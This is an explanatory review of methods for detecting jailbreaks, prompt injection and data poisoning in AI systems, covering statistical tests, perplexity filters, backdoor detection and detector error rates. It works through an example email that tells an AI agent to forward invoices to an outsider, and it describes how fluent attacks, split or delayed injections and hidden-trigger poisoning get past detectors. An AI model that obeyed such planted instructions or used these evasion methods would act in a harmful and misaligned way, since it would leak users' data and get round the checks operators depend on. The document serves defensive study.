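# Detecting adversarial influence on AI systems from statistics, meaning and patterns over time

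## What is adversarial influence, and what does a detector measure?

Adversarial influence on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to change how the system behaves, against the wishes of its operator or user, through the material the system reads or learns from. An attacker can do this with a prompt, a picture, an email, a web page or a batch of training examples, without breaking into a computer or altering program code. A detector is a procedure that looks for such attempts, either in the material or in what the system does after reading it.

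The simplest examples of adversarial influence involve image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, 2026) describes how a few well-placed stickers on a stop sign can make a car's vision system read it as a yield sign. Language models are more exposed because they accept almost any text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes many of their weaknesses to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. A sentence inside a document arrives in the same form as the request to summarise that document. Databases have long had a similar flaw, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command.

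A language model receives text as tokens, which are short units such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. As it processes them, each layer computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so the embedding of a reminder about an unpaid bill is closer to that of a note about late payment than to that of a recipe. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a mail program or a browser, reads the result and uses it to choose its next step.

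### What the system reads, and what can enter with it

Each kind of input is open to different people, and so to a different form of influence.

| What the system reads | Who can write there | Form of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Images and other sensor data | Anyone who can alter the object or the file | Adversarial example |
| The user's prompt | The user | Jailbreak |
| A conversation, or several of them | The user | Jailbreak built up over several messages; decomposition attack |
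| E-mails, web pages, retrieved documents, tool results | Third parties | Prompt injection; poisoning of a document store |
| The agent's stored memory | Anyone whose text reached an earlier session | Poisoning |
| Training data | Anyone who publishes or contributes material | Poisoning |

The NIST glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, such as the altered stop sign. The term also covers text, though most people associate it with images.

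A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation designed to get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Vassilev and colleagues sort the manual techniques into two groups. Some, such as role-play, make the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Others put the request in a form the model can process but its safety training did not cover, such as an encoding or a less common language. This difference affects detection because an encoded request looks odd, while a role-play can read like ordinary prose.

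Prompt injection means planting an instruction in material that the system should treat as data, but usage varies. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes that "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" often denote the same attack, and uses "prompt injection" for both. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of the research literature, separates them by route, with jailbreaks coming through the user's own messages and injections through outside sources such as files or web content. Separating them by route is more useful for detection because it helps a defender work out where to look and whom the attack harms. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection. The audit also found that jailbreaking received more research attention, with 2,869 mentions of jailbreaking techniques across 712 papers, against 472 mentions of prompt injection across 192.

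Developers try to settle which instructions have authority by ranking their sources. OpenAI trains its models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions and, last, anything a tool returns. An e-mail that an agent opens is a tool result, so an instruction inside it has no authority of its own, although the model may still follow it. The consequences then depend on what the model can do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes attacks that only elicit unsafe text from attacks that change what an application does. The same manipulation that makes a chatbot produce forbidden text can make a connected agent read, write or send data, or execute code.

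Poisoning means planting material in training data, a document store or an agent's memory to change how the system later behaves. Developers scrape training data from many websites, and some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The planted material may teach the model to respond to a trigger word that would otherwise have no effect.

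In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks that run over several messages, distinguishes three scopes of observation: a single turn, a whole session, and several linked sessions. If the attacker spreads the requests over separate sessions and combines the answers elsewhere, no single session contains the goal, and reading each message more carefully will not reveal it.

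A plain request to a chatbot for help with a crime falls outside the definition because, although the request is harmful, it doesn't try to defeat the model's refusal. Many safety classifiers flag such requests together with jailbreaks. This is reasonable in a product, but it makes test results harder to interpret, because success on undisguised requests is weak evidence of success on disguised ones. Conversely, an instruction to forward some invoices can be adversarial, but a classifier of harmful content is unlikely to flag it because nothing in it looks harmful.

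Honest persuasion is harder to separate from adversarial influence. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists persuasion as one of seven families of jailbreak technique, along with impersonation, encoding and others. But a customer who shows a refund agent a genuine receipt and argues that the rules cover his case also changes what the system does, using reasons the operator wants it to weigh. A forged receipt might contain the same words. Whether the influence is adversarial depends on the sender's honesty and the operator's wishes, which a detector that has only the text can at best infer.

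### A score, a threshold and three questions

A detector assigns each input or interaction a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separately evaluates whether attacks score higher than harmless prompts and how well the detector decides which prompts to allow or block. A detector that ranks prompts well can still make poor decisions if its threshold is badly set. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs, and raising it does the opposite.

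One can sort detectors by the question that their score answers.

- **How unusual is this?** Statistical detection measures how far an input departs from the distribution of normal inputs. The measure may be perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model, or the distance of an embedding from those of ordinary documents.
- **What does this ask for?** Semantic detection judges what a text means, requests or tries to achieve. A typical tool is a second language model that labels prompts under a written policy.
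- **How is this developing?** Temporal detection follows messages, actions or requests over a sequence. A detector that does so while the interaction is still running is a monitor.

This division sorts detectors by the evidence they use, and it is not an agreed standard. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks rather than detectors, by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence with pattern, semantic and behavioural layers, which partly overlap with this division. Radanliev and colleagues mapped the publications on attacks against agents and found the terminology fragmented.

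Many methods also combine two kinds of evidence. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) treats a statistical quantity, the model's uncertainty at each token, as a time series. The method looks for a lasting change from a baseline set by the operator's own system prompt, so the score reflects both how unusual the text is and how it develops from token to token. *Grading the Graders* (2026) uses a different combination to monitor a model's responses for deviations from a baseline. The early version flagged 92% of harmless cases once the inputs became realistically varied. Comparing each response only with the baseline for the same test prompt reduced that to 30%. Adding embeddings, which carry meaning, then raised the share of weak attacks caught to 75% without adding false alarms.

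### The office agent

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its mailbox, and an employee asks the agent to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from an outside sender, looks like a routine supplier notice but contains an instruction for any assistant that processes it to forward all invoices in the mailbox to an outside address.

A statistical detector compares the e-mail with the company's usual correspondence. The message stands out if the attacker hid the instruction in a string of encoded characters, but there may be nothing unusual to measure if he wrote it in plain business English, since supplier e-mails routinely mention invoices and forwarding.

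A semantic detector can identify that the sentence is an instruction, that it addresses the assistant and not the employee, and that it asks for financial documents to leave the company. But the wording alone does not determine whether the sentence is an attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." This is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Similarly, a request that would be normal from a colleague may be an attack when it comes from a stranger. A semantic detector therefore needs the employee's request and information about the sender, but many detectors receive only the text.

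Temporal detection examines the order of events. The employee asked for a summary. Opening the messages fits that request, but searching for invoices and preparing to forward them to an address the employee never mentioned does not. This evidence exists even if every filter missed the planted sentence. However, it comes late, so a monitor has to stop the forwarding before the mail program carries it out. A detector that reads only the agent's final answer can miss the attack, because the agent can forward the invoices and still deliver a good summary. *Grading the Graders* tested attacks in which the model carries out an injected instruction and leaves no sign of it in its output, and caught 60% of them with every set of features it tried.

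Small changes to the attack change which detector has to catch it. Chang and colleagues describe injections that take effect only under a condition, for instance once the user asks to pay an invoice. Such an injection does nothing during the summary, so there is no behaviour to flag. The attacker can also split the instruction between two e-mails, so that a filter that inspects each message separately finds both harmless. Or the attacker can use the e-mail to tell the agent to remember a rule about copying invoices to a certain address. When the agent retrieves this rule from memory in a later session, it may treat it as trusted guidance, although a stranger wrote it.

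### How often the alarm is wrong

Four measures describe how well a detector performs. Recall is the share of attacks that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

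A detector's measured error rates depend on whether the tester counts injections that failed to sway the model as harmless inputs or as attacks. *BASIS* (2026) computes its ordinary false-positive rate on clean inputs only and keeps a separate rate for inputs that contain a failed injection.

Recall, the false-positive rate and the AUC do not depend on how common attacks are. Precision does. If π stands for the share of cases that are attacks, then, in the form that Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use:

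precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

If a service handles a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, a detector with 95% recall catches 95 attacks and misses five. The other 999,900 requests are harmless, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of them that set off an alarm.

| | At a 1% false-positive rate | At a 0.05% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
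| Attacks caught | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 1% | about 16% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, only about one alarm in a hundred is a real attack. Better recall hardly helps, because a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still have a precision of about 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless requests. Accuracy is misleading here, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time.

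The figure of 100 attacks is an illustration. Nobody has a reliable count for most services, and Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of an organisation's sessions. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that they audited, however, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. They then measured how one of their own detectors performs when attacks are rarer. The detector, a simple statistical model that combines which tools an agent called with features such as session length, had a fairly good AUC of 0.879. On a test set made up half of attacks, its recall was 77% and its false-positive rate was 19%, which gives a precision of about 80%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% it was 0.4%.

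*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) found the same effect in a related task, where language models judged whether another model's answers concealed a manipulative intention. Precision was high only when such answers were common, and it had collapsed by the time their share fell to 5% of cases.

The 95% recall in the worked example is also generous. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested several prompt-injection detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%, using a benchmark that combined several sources in order to be difficult, and found recall between 0.9% and 12.5%. Applied to the million requests above, the best of these detectors would find 12 or 13 of the 100 attacks and raise the same 10,000 false alarms. Because the benchmark was designed to be difficult, these figures do not predict how the detectors would perform in any particular company, but they make it hard to justify blocking requests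 automatically based on such a score.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. In Abbasi and colleagues' setting, an alert sends a finished session to an analyst, so a false alarm wastes the analyst's time. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies detectors that screen requests before they reach the model, so a false alarm blocks a harmless request. One of these detectors had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.98 on data like its training data, but it still flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, and ordinary office mail would presumably provoke fewer.

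A false-positive rate therefore depends on the harmless cases used to measure it. Abbasi and colleagues tested their combined detector on both ordinary sessions and harmless sessions that resemble attacks. It flagged 12% of the ordinary sessions and 39% of the lookalikes. With the attack rate held at 2%, its precision was 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary sessions and 3.9% when they were all lookalikes.

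## Can a manipulated input be recognised by its statistics?

Statistical detection began with image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, so researchers looked for traces of the change in the pixel values. They hoped that altered pictures, as a group, would follow a different distribution from the training pictures.

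### Comparing groups of inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples must differ statistically from the training data. They reasoned that a classifier learns the distribution of its training data, so if adversarial examples followed that distribution too, the classifier would label them correctly and they would not be adversarial. This argument is loose, because a classifier also mislabels some ordinary pictures, and it doesn't establish how many examples a test needs to detect the difference.

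To find it they used a two-sample test, which takes two sets of inputs, X and Y, and estimates whether both could have come from the same distribution. The test relies on a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(X, Y) = the largest value, over all functions f in a chosen family, of (average of f over X − average of f over Y)

Each function f turns a picture into a number. One might measure the brightness of the border, another the thickness of the strokes. The MMD is the largest gap that any function in the family gives between its average on one set and its average on the other. The family contains only smooth functions of limited size, because otherwise the gap could be arbitrarily large.

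Nobody has to try the functions one by one. Grosse and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel, a formula that gives two pictures a similarity close to 1 if their pixels nearly match and close to 0 if they differ greatly. With such a kernel the distance reduces to three averages:

MMD² = (average similarity within X) + (average similarity within Y) − 2 × (average similarity between X and Y)

If the pictures in X resemble those in Y as much as they resemble one another, the terms cancel and the distance is close to zero. But two random samples from one source never match exactly, so some gap arises by chance. Grosse and colleagues estimated how large a gap chance alone produces by resampling the data 10,000 times. The test raised an alarm if chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one less than 5% of the time. On harmless data it raised no alarm in about 95% of trials, as expected with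 a 5% threshold.

The experiments covered handwritten digits, Android applications and medical measurements. With 50 adversarial examples, the test detected most attacks in all 200 repetitions. It needed only 10 examples to detect an attack that made large changes to the digits, but 100 for one that altered about 20 pixels per digit. It failed to detect an attack that altered about a single pixel, even with 500 examples. The test therefore responds to the size of a change, whether the change is adversarial or harmless. Mirroring the digits, a harmless change, raised the MMD from 0.105 to 0.306, while the 20-pixel attack raised it only to 0.14.

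The test can show that a batch of pictures differs from the training data, but it cannot identify which pictures were altered, and it loses power when only a few were. A single picture gives almost no information about the distribution it came from, and every ordinary set contains some odd pictures. This limits the test's practical use, because a car approaching a doctored stop sign must respond before it can collect a batch of 50 pictures. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged this limit and, for single inputs, trained the classifier itself with an extra output class for adversarial examples. The classifier caught more than 80% of them on two of the three datasets.

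Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten detectors they examined, including both of these. The MMD test failed to detect their attack even with 10,000 colour images. Researchers still study two-sample tests for adversarial images, for example in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) and *USAD* (2026).

### What a robust detector would imply

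The failure of particular detectors does not rule out a better one. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how much it would have to achieve.

A detector is robust at distance ε, where distance measures how much the pixels have changed, if it labels the original picture correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the picture as suspicious. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector could use it to build a robust classifier, which would label altered pictures correctly up to distance ε/2 without the option of rejecting any.

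The classifier first runs the detector on the incoming picture and, if the detector accepts it, outputs the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that picture's label. The search always succeeds, because the unaltered original lies within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any picture that the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered picture, which is at most ε/2 from the original, so the found picture is at most ε from the original. The detector never accepts a picture under a wrong label within that distance, so the classifier's answer is correct. Coding theory uses the same argument to show that a code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

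Robust classification has proved very difficult, so the theorem can be used to check whether a detector's reported accuracy is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. One had a reported accuracy of 75% on small colour images against changes of up to 2.9 units, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45 units. The best classifier known at the time reached 30%. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied breakthroughs in robust classification, though none of the researchers claimed one. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of them tested their detector against a fixed set of attacks and took the result as evidence about all attacks.

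The title includes the word "nearly" because the classifier is robust at only half the detector's distance, and its search through neighbouring pictures is far too slow for a real neural network. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast robust classifier did. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely to help much, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by training data than by computing power, and the construction needs no additional data. Results for systems with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. A certified classifier reached 39% accuracy at one distance, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice that distance.

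The proof also requires a distance measure under which a direct route is never longer than a detour. Measuring a sticker's size by the pixels it covers does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not apply to the stickers on the stop sign.

### Perplexity

Attackers face different constraints with text than with images. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that people do not inspect a language model's inputs, so an attacker gains little by keeping the changes small. The main constraint is computation, because an automated search for a string of tokens that defeats a model's refusal took 100,000 to a million times as much as an attack on an image classifier. The strings that such searches produced in 2023 were also gibberish, so it was worth trying to detect them with a simple statistic.

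That statistic is perplexity. A language model assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For a text of t tokens, perplexity is

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose that a model assigns these probabilities to a four-token text:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
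| Please | 1/8 | −2.08 |
| send | 1/4 | −1.39 |
| the | 1/2 | −0.69 |
| invoice | 1/4 | −1.39 |

The logarithms add up to −5.55 and average −1.39. Reversing the sign of the average and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last token were instead a stray word fragment with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity would rise to about 28.

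Because perplexity is an average over the whole text, a short strange passage can go undetected in a long ordinary text. For example, a text might have 90 tokens with a perplexity of 10, followed by 10 tokens with a perplexity of 1,000. In base-10 logarithms these values are 1 and 3, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, and the perplexity of the whole text is 10 to the power 1.2, or about 16. With 990 ordinary tokens instead of 90, it would be about 10.5, and no usable threshold would flag either text.

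A windowed filter solves this by computing perplexity separately for short stretches of text and using the highest value. With a window of 10 tokens, the last window in the example scores 1,000 however long the text before it is. But if the boundary between two windows cuts the strange string in half, each window holds five ordinary and five strange tokens and scores only 100. A window that slides along the text one token at a time avoids this, but it creates more windows and so more chances for harmless unusual text to set off an alarm.

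### Strange strings and ordinary oddities

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on five open models of about seven billion parameters. The attacks were harmful requests followed by machine-optimised strings. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a standard collection of harmful requests without such strings, so that none of these requests would set off the filter. Used this way, a perplexity filter detects the added strings, and other safeguards have to deal with the harmful content. The plain filter let through 1% of the attacks on one model and none on the other four, and the windowed filter caught them all.

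The filters also flagged many ordinary instructions. Averaged over the five models, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% across the models. In the service with a million requests and 100 attacks, a false-positive rate of 8.9% would produce about 89,000 false alarms. Even if the filter caught every attack, only about 0.1% of the requests it flagged would be attacks. Jain and colleagues called dropping one in ten harmless queries untenable. They thought the filter was more useful as a first stage that sends suspicious prompts to other defences, or as one source of evidence in a search for malicious users.

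Jain and colleagues also tried attacks that took the filter into account. Almost all of these passed the plain filter, and about 20% passed the windowed one, but the strings now worked only about as well as the same request without a string. This was encouraging, because attackers had overcome image detectors without such a loss of effect. But Jain and colleagues recognised that the result depended on the weakness of the search programs available in 2023.

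In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) looked more closely at the false alarms. They used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, to compute the perplexity of 1,407 machine-made attack prompts and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts scored above 1,000. The rest included the search program's starting strings, which are rows of exclamation marks that do not work as attacks. These scored below 18 because repeated exclamation marks are easy to predict. Every attack prompt that might work scored above 200.

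Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. They were mostly short, a single word or phrase from the middle of a conversation, and often contained code, mathematics, spelling mistakes or a language other than English. A short text gives the model little context for its predictions and has few other tokens to offset an unlikely one in the average. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), also using GPT-2, reports a perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd", so a threshold of 1,000 would flag the typing error as an attack.

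Length helps separate attack prompts from ordinary ones, because an attack prompt contains a complete request followed by a long string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a second classifier on only perplexity and the number of tokens. They compared it with a plain perplexity threshold using the F2 score, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to recall. The best threshold, about 1,000, scored 87.2%, and the classifier scored 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working machine-made attack prompts in the test set and, judging by the published scores, raised almost no false alarms among some 26,000 ordinary prompts.

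That is a much better result than Jain and colleagues obtained, but the ordinary test prompts came from the same seven sources as the training prompts, mostly prepared datasets of questions and instructions. Real traffic is messier. The office agent's mailbox, for example, contains supplier notices full of account numbers, order codes and addresses. If a model splits numbers into groups of three digits, as some do, it can predict a random group correctly no more than one time in 1,000 on average. A window filled with such groups therefore has a perplexity of about 1,000 even in an honest invoice, and the length of the message doesn't help distinguish it from an attack.

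### Why fluent attacks pass

The same classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. These were long prompts in normal English, with normal perplexity.

More data or a better threshold would not have helped, and a little statistics shows why. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) states the condition under which perplexity is the best possible test: one has to decide whether a text is a random sequence of tokens or a sequence drawn from the language model's own distribution. If the vocabulary has V tokens, a random sequence of length t has the probability (1/V) to the power t. By the definition of perplexity, the model gives the same sequence the probability (1/perplexity) to the power t. The ratio of the two is

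(perplexity / V)ᵗ

For texts of equal length, a higher perplexity always means stronger evidence of random tokens. The machine-optimised strings of 2023 were close enough to random for perplexity to detect them. The fingerprint paper found almost perfect separation between real chatbot queries and strings produced by the same kind of search. Those strings were secret test phrases that help a developer recognise a stolen copy of a model.

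A fluent attack breaks the condition. The person or program writing it chooses tokens with roughly the probabilities of ordinary prose, so the comparison is between two kinds of prose and the formula above no longer applies. Perplexity also has little to do with what a sentence means. In the film example, "This film is bad" means the opposite of "This film is good", but its perplexity of 237 is much closer to that sentence's than the misspelled version's is. The plain-English instruction to forward the office's invoices would probably have a lower perplexity than the genuine order numbers above it.

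Automated attacks have since become fluent as well. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) compared strings from the 2023 search method with newer ones that take little computation to produce and work on several models. Median perplexity was 29,885 for the older strings and 23 for the newer ones, which is within the range of ordinary instructions, so a filter tuned to the older strings misses the newer ones. In the same experiments, a guard model that read the answers instead of the prompts cut the success rate of the new attacks from 76.9% to 17.5%, averaged over 13 models, so the harm was still detectable in the answers.

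Unusually low perplexity is also an unreliable sign of manipulation. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) examined adversarial documents planted for a question-answering system to retrieve. In a collection of general-knowledge passages, the clean documents had a mean perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, while the adversarial ones had a mean of 12.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1. A few very strange passages raise the clean mean, so most clean documents must lie well below it. Perplexity separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.548, barely better than chance. In a collection of financial texts, the adversarial documents were more fluent than the clean ones, so flagging low perplexity would have caught some of them, but also the clearest legitimate passages.

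### Where perplexity filters stand

Recent comparisons support this conclusion. *DecipherGuard* (2025) tested three existing safeguards, including a perplexity filter, on ten kinds of jailbreak, and none stopped more than 57.5% of the attempts. In the audit *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records of fluent attacks. Researchers now use perplexity filters mainly as a baseline for new detectors, as in *SelfGrader* (2026) and *PVDetector* (2026).

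Setting the threshold remains difficult in practice, even in these comparisons. *PVDetector* sets it for each method so that at most one of 100 harmless queries raises an alarm. With so small a sample, the true false-positive rate could easily be several times higher than 1%. A defender also cannot copy a threshold from another system, because perplexities from different language models are not comparable. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points this out and proposes computing perplexity from the frequencies of short token sequences instead. *LatentBreak* (2025) implemented filters based on the protected model and on a separate one, and found that strange passages stand out much less clearly with some models than with others.

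Other work tries to get more information from the token probabilities. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores each token in light of its neighbours, so it needs no fixed window and can show where in a prompt the suspicious passage lies. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* also uses these probabilities, to search for a lasting change in entropy. Other detectors measure distances between a model's activations.

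*Broken-Token* (2025) uses the average number of characters per token, a statistic that takes less computation and needs no language model. The program that divides text into tokens has a single token for most common words but breaks an encoded or scrambled string into many short pieces, which lowers the average. A filter of this kind could catch the encoded version of the office attack, but not the plain-English one.

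## Do poisoned documents and training examples stand out from the rest?

A detector with access to a whole collection can compare its items with one another. The collection can be a training set, a store of documents that a model searches, or an agent's memory. An item that looks ordinary by itself may differ from everything else with the same label, or resemble a few other items too closely.

The two best-known methods date from 2018 and look for backdoors in classifiers' training data. A backdoor is a learned response to a trigger. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a particular sticker to the training set and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained network then classifies any stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit sign, but it still classifies other signs correctly, so ordinary testing does not reveal the problem.

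### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the network that has learned the backdoor to find the examples responsible for it. The trigger is strong evidence for the attacker's label, so training amplifies it in the network's activations, even if it covers only one pixel. The raw pixels gave too weak a signal to detect. The procedure has six steps:

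1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Take all examples with one label and record each one's activations at a late layer.
3. Compute the mean of these activations and subtract it from each example.
4. Find the direction v along which the resulting points vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection, (centred activations · v)², which measures how far it lies from the mean along that direction.
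6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for the other labels, and retrain.

Two dimensions are enough to show the calculation, though real activations have hundreds or more. Suppose six examples share a label and one of them, F, is poisoned. The mean of their activations is (3, 3).

| Example | Activations | After subtracting the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
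| B | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| C | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
| D | (2, 3) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| E | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| F (poisoned) | (8, 8) | (5, 5) | 50 |

The centred points spread most along the diagonal, so v is (1, 1)/√2. The projection of F onto v is (5 + 5)/√2, or about 7.1, which gives F a score of 50 when squared. No clean example scores above 4.5. F largely determines v, because this one distant point adds more variation than the five clean points together.

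Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures with 5,000 training examples for each of ten labels. They gave one label 250 or 500 extra pictures that were mislabelled and carried a small mark. In their main results, the removal step missed at most 7 poisoned pictures when they had added 500, and between 0 and 57 when they had added 250. The two attacks with the most missed pictures, 57 and 24, were also the ones the network had learned least well, which fits the idea that the method depends on the network having learned the trigger. Even in the worst case, retraining cut the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2%.

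The method also discards many clean pictures. It removes one and a half times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects, and does this for every label because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. With 250 poisoned pictures, it removes 375 from each of ten labels, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of these are clean, a false-positive rate of 7%. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not suffer.

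### What the method assumes about the poison

Tran and colleagues also give a condition under which the method is sure to separate the two groups, up to a small error. If ε is the poisoned share of the examples and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, it is enough that

(distance between the mean clean and mean poisoned activations)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

For the guarantee to hold, the two means must lie about 7.7 standard deviations apart when 10% of the data is poisoned, and about 24.5 when 1% is. The method may still work at smaller distances, but the guarantee requires rarer poison to be more distinct. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, a 2025 study of the method on code models, reports attacks that always succeeded with 1% of the training data poisoned.

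*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar idea, that a network gives a poisoned stop sign and a genuine speed limit sign the same label for different reasons, and the difference should be visible in its activations. The method takes the last hidden layer's activations for one label, reduces them to ten dimensions and splits them into two clusters. It produces two clusters even when there is no poison, so the defender has to judge whether one of them is poisoned. Examples with clean labels split roughly in half, or 70 to 30 at worst, while poisoned examples formed a small cluster of their own. A slower check worked best: retraining without one cluster and seeing whether the new network gives those examples a different label. On handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the clustering separated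 poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly, but poison made up at least 10% of the examples with the targeted label in these tests.

Both methods therefore assume that the examples have labels, that poison is a noticeable share of one label, and that poisoned examples differ from clean ones more than clean ones differ from each other. An attacker can break the last assumption. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) made poisoned pictures that produce network activations similar to the target class's. The researchers then ran spectral signatures on 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and told the detector which class to search. Although the detector could flag 135 pictures, it found none of the poisoned ones for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them for one pair. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers,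 such as a single pixel, can leave poisoned and clean examples poorly separated.

### A fixed number of documents in a growing corpus

Language models learn from far larger collections, and researchers long assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, so that a successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

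The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned one to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

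These behaviours are narrow. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models later receive, or whether more complicated behaviour, such as a harmful action by an agent, takes more poisoned documents to teach. A windowed perplexity filter would probably find the gibberish documents, but not fluent German ones.

If the number of poisoned documents stays constant, detecting them gets harder as the corpus grows. Suppose documents average 1,000 tokens and a detector catches all 250 poisoned ones at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

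| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Documents | 12 million | 260 million |
| False alarms | about 12,000 | about 260,000 |
| Precision | about 2% | about 0.1% |
| False-positive rate at which half the alarms are real | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in about a million |

Nobody could check 260,000 flagged documents by hand to find the 250 poisoned ones, but a developer who only wants a clean model can discard them all, since losing one document in a thousand does little harm. For this purpose, recall matters more than precision, and it doesn't have to be perfect. If 100 poisoned documents are too few for the attack to work, a filter that removes 60% of the 250 defeats it. The attacker can respond by planting 1,000, and the filter then has to remove 90% of them.

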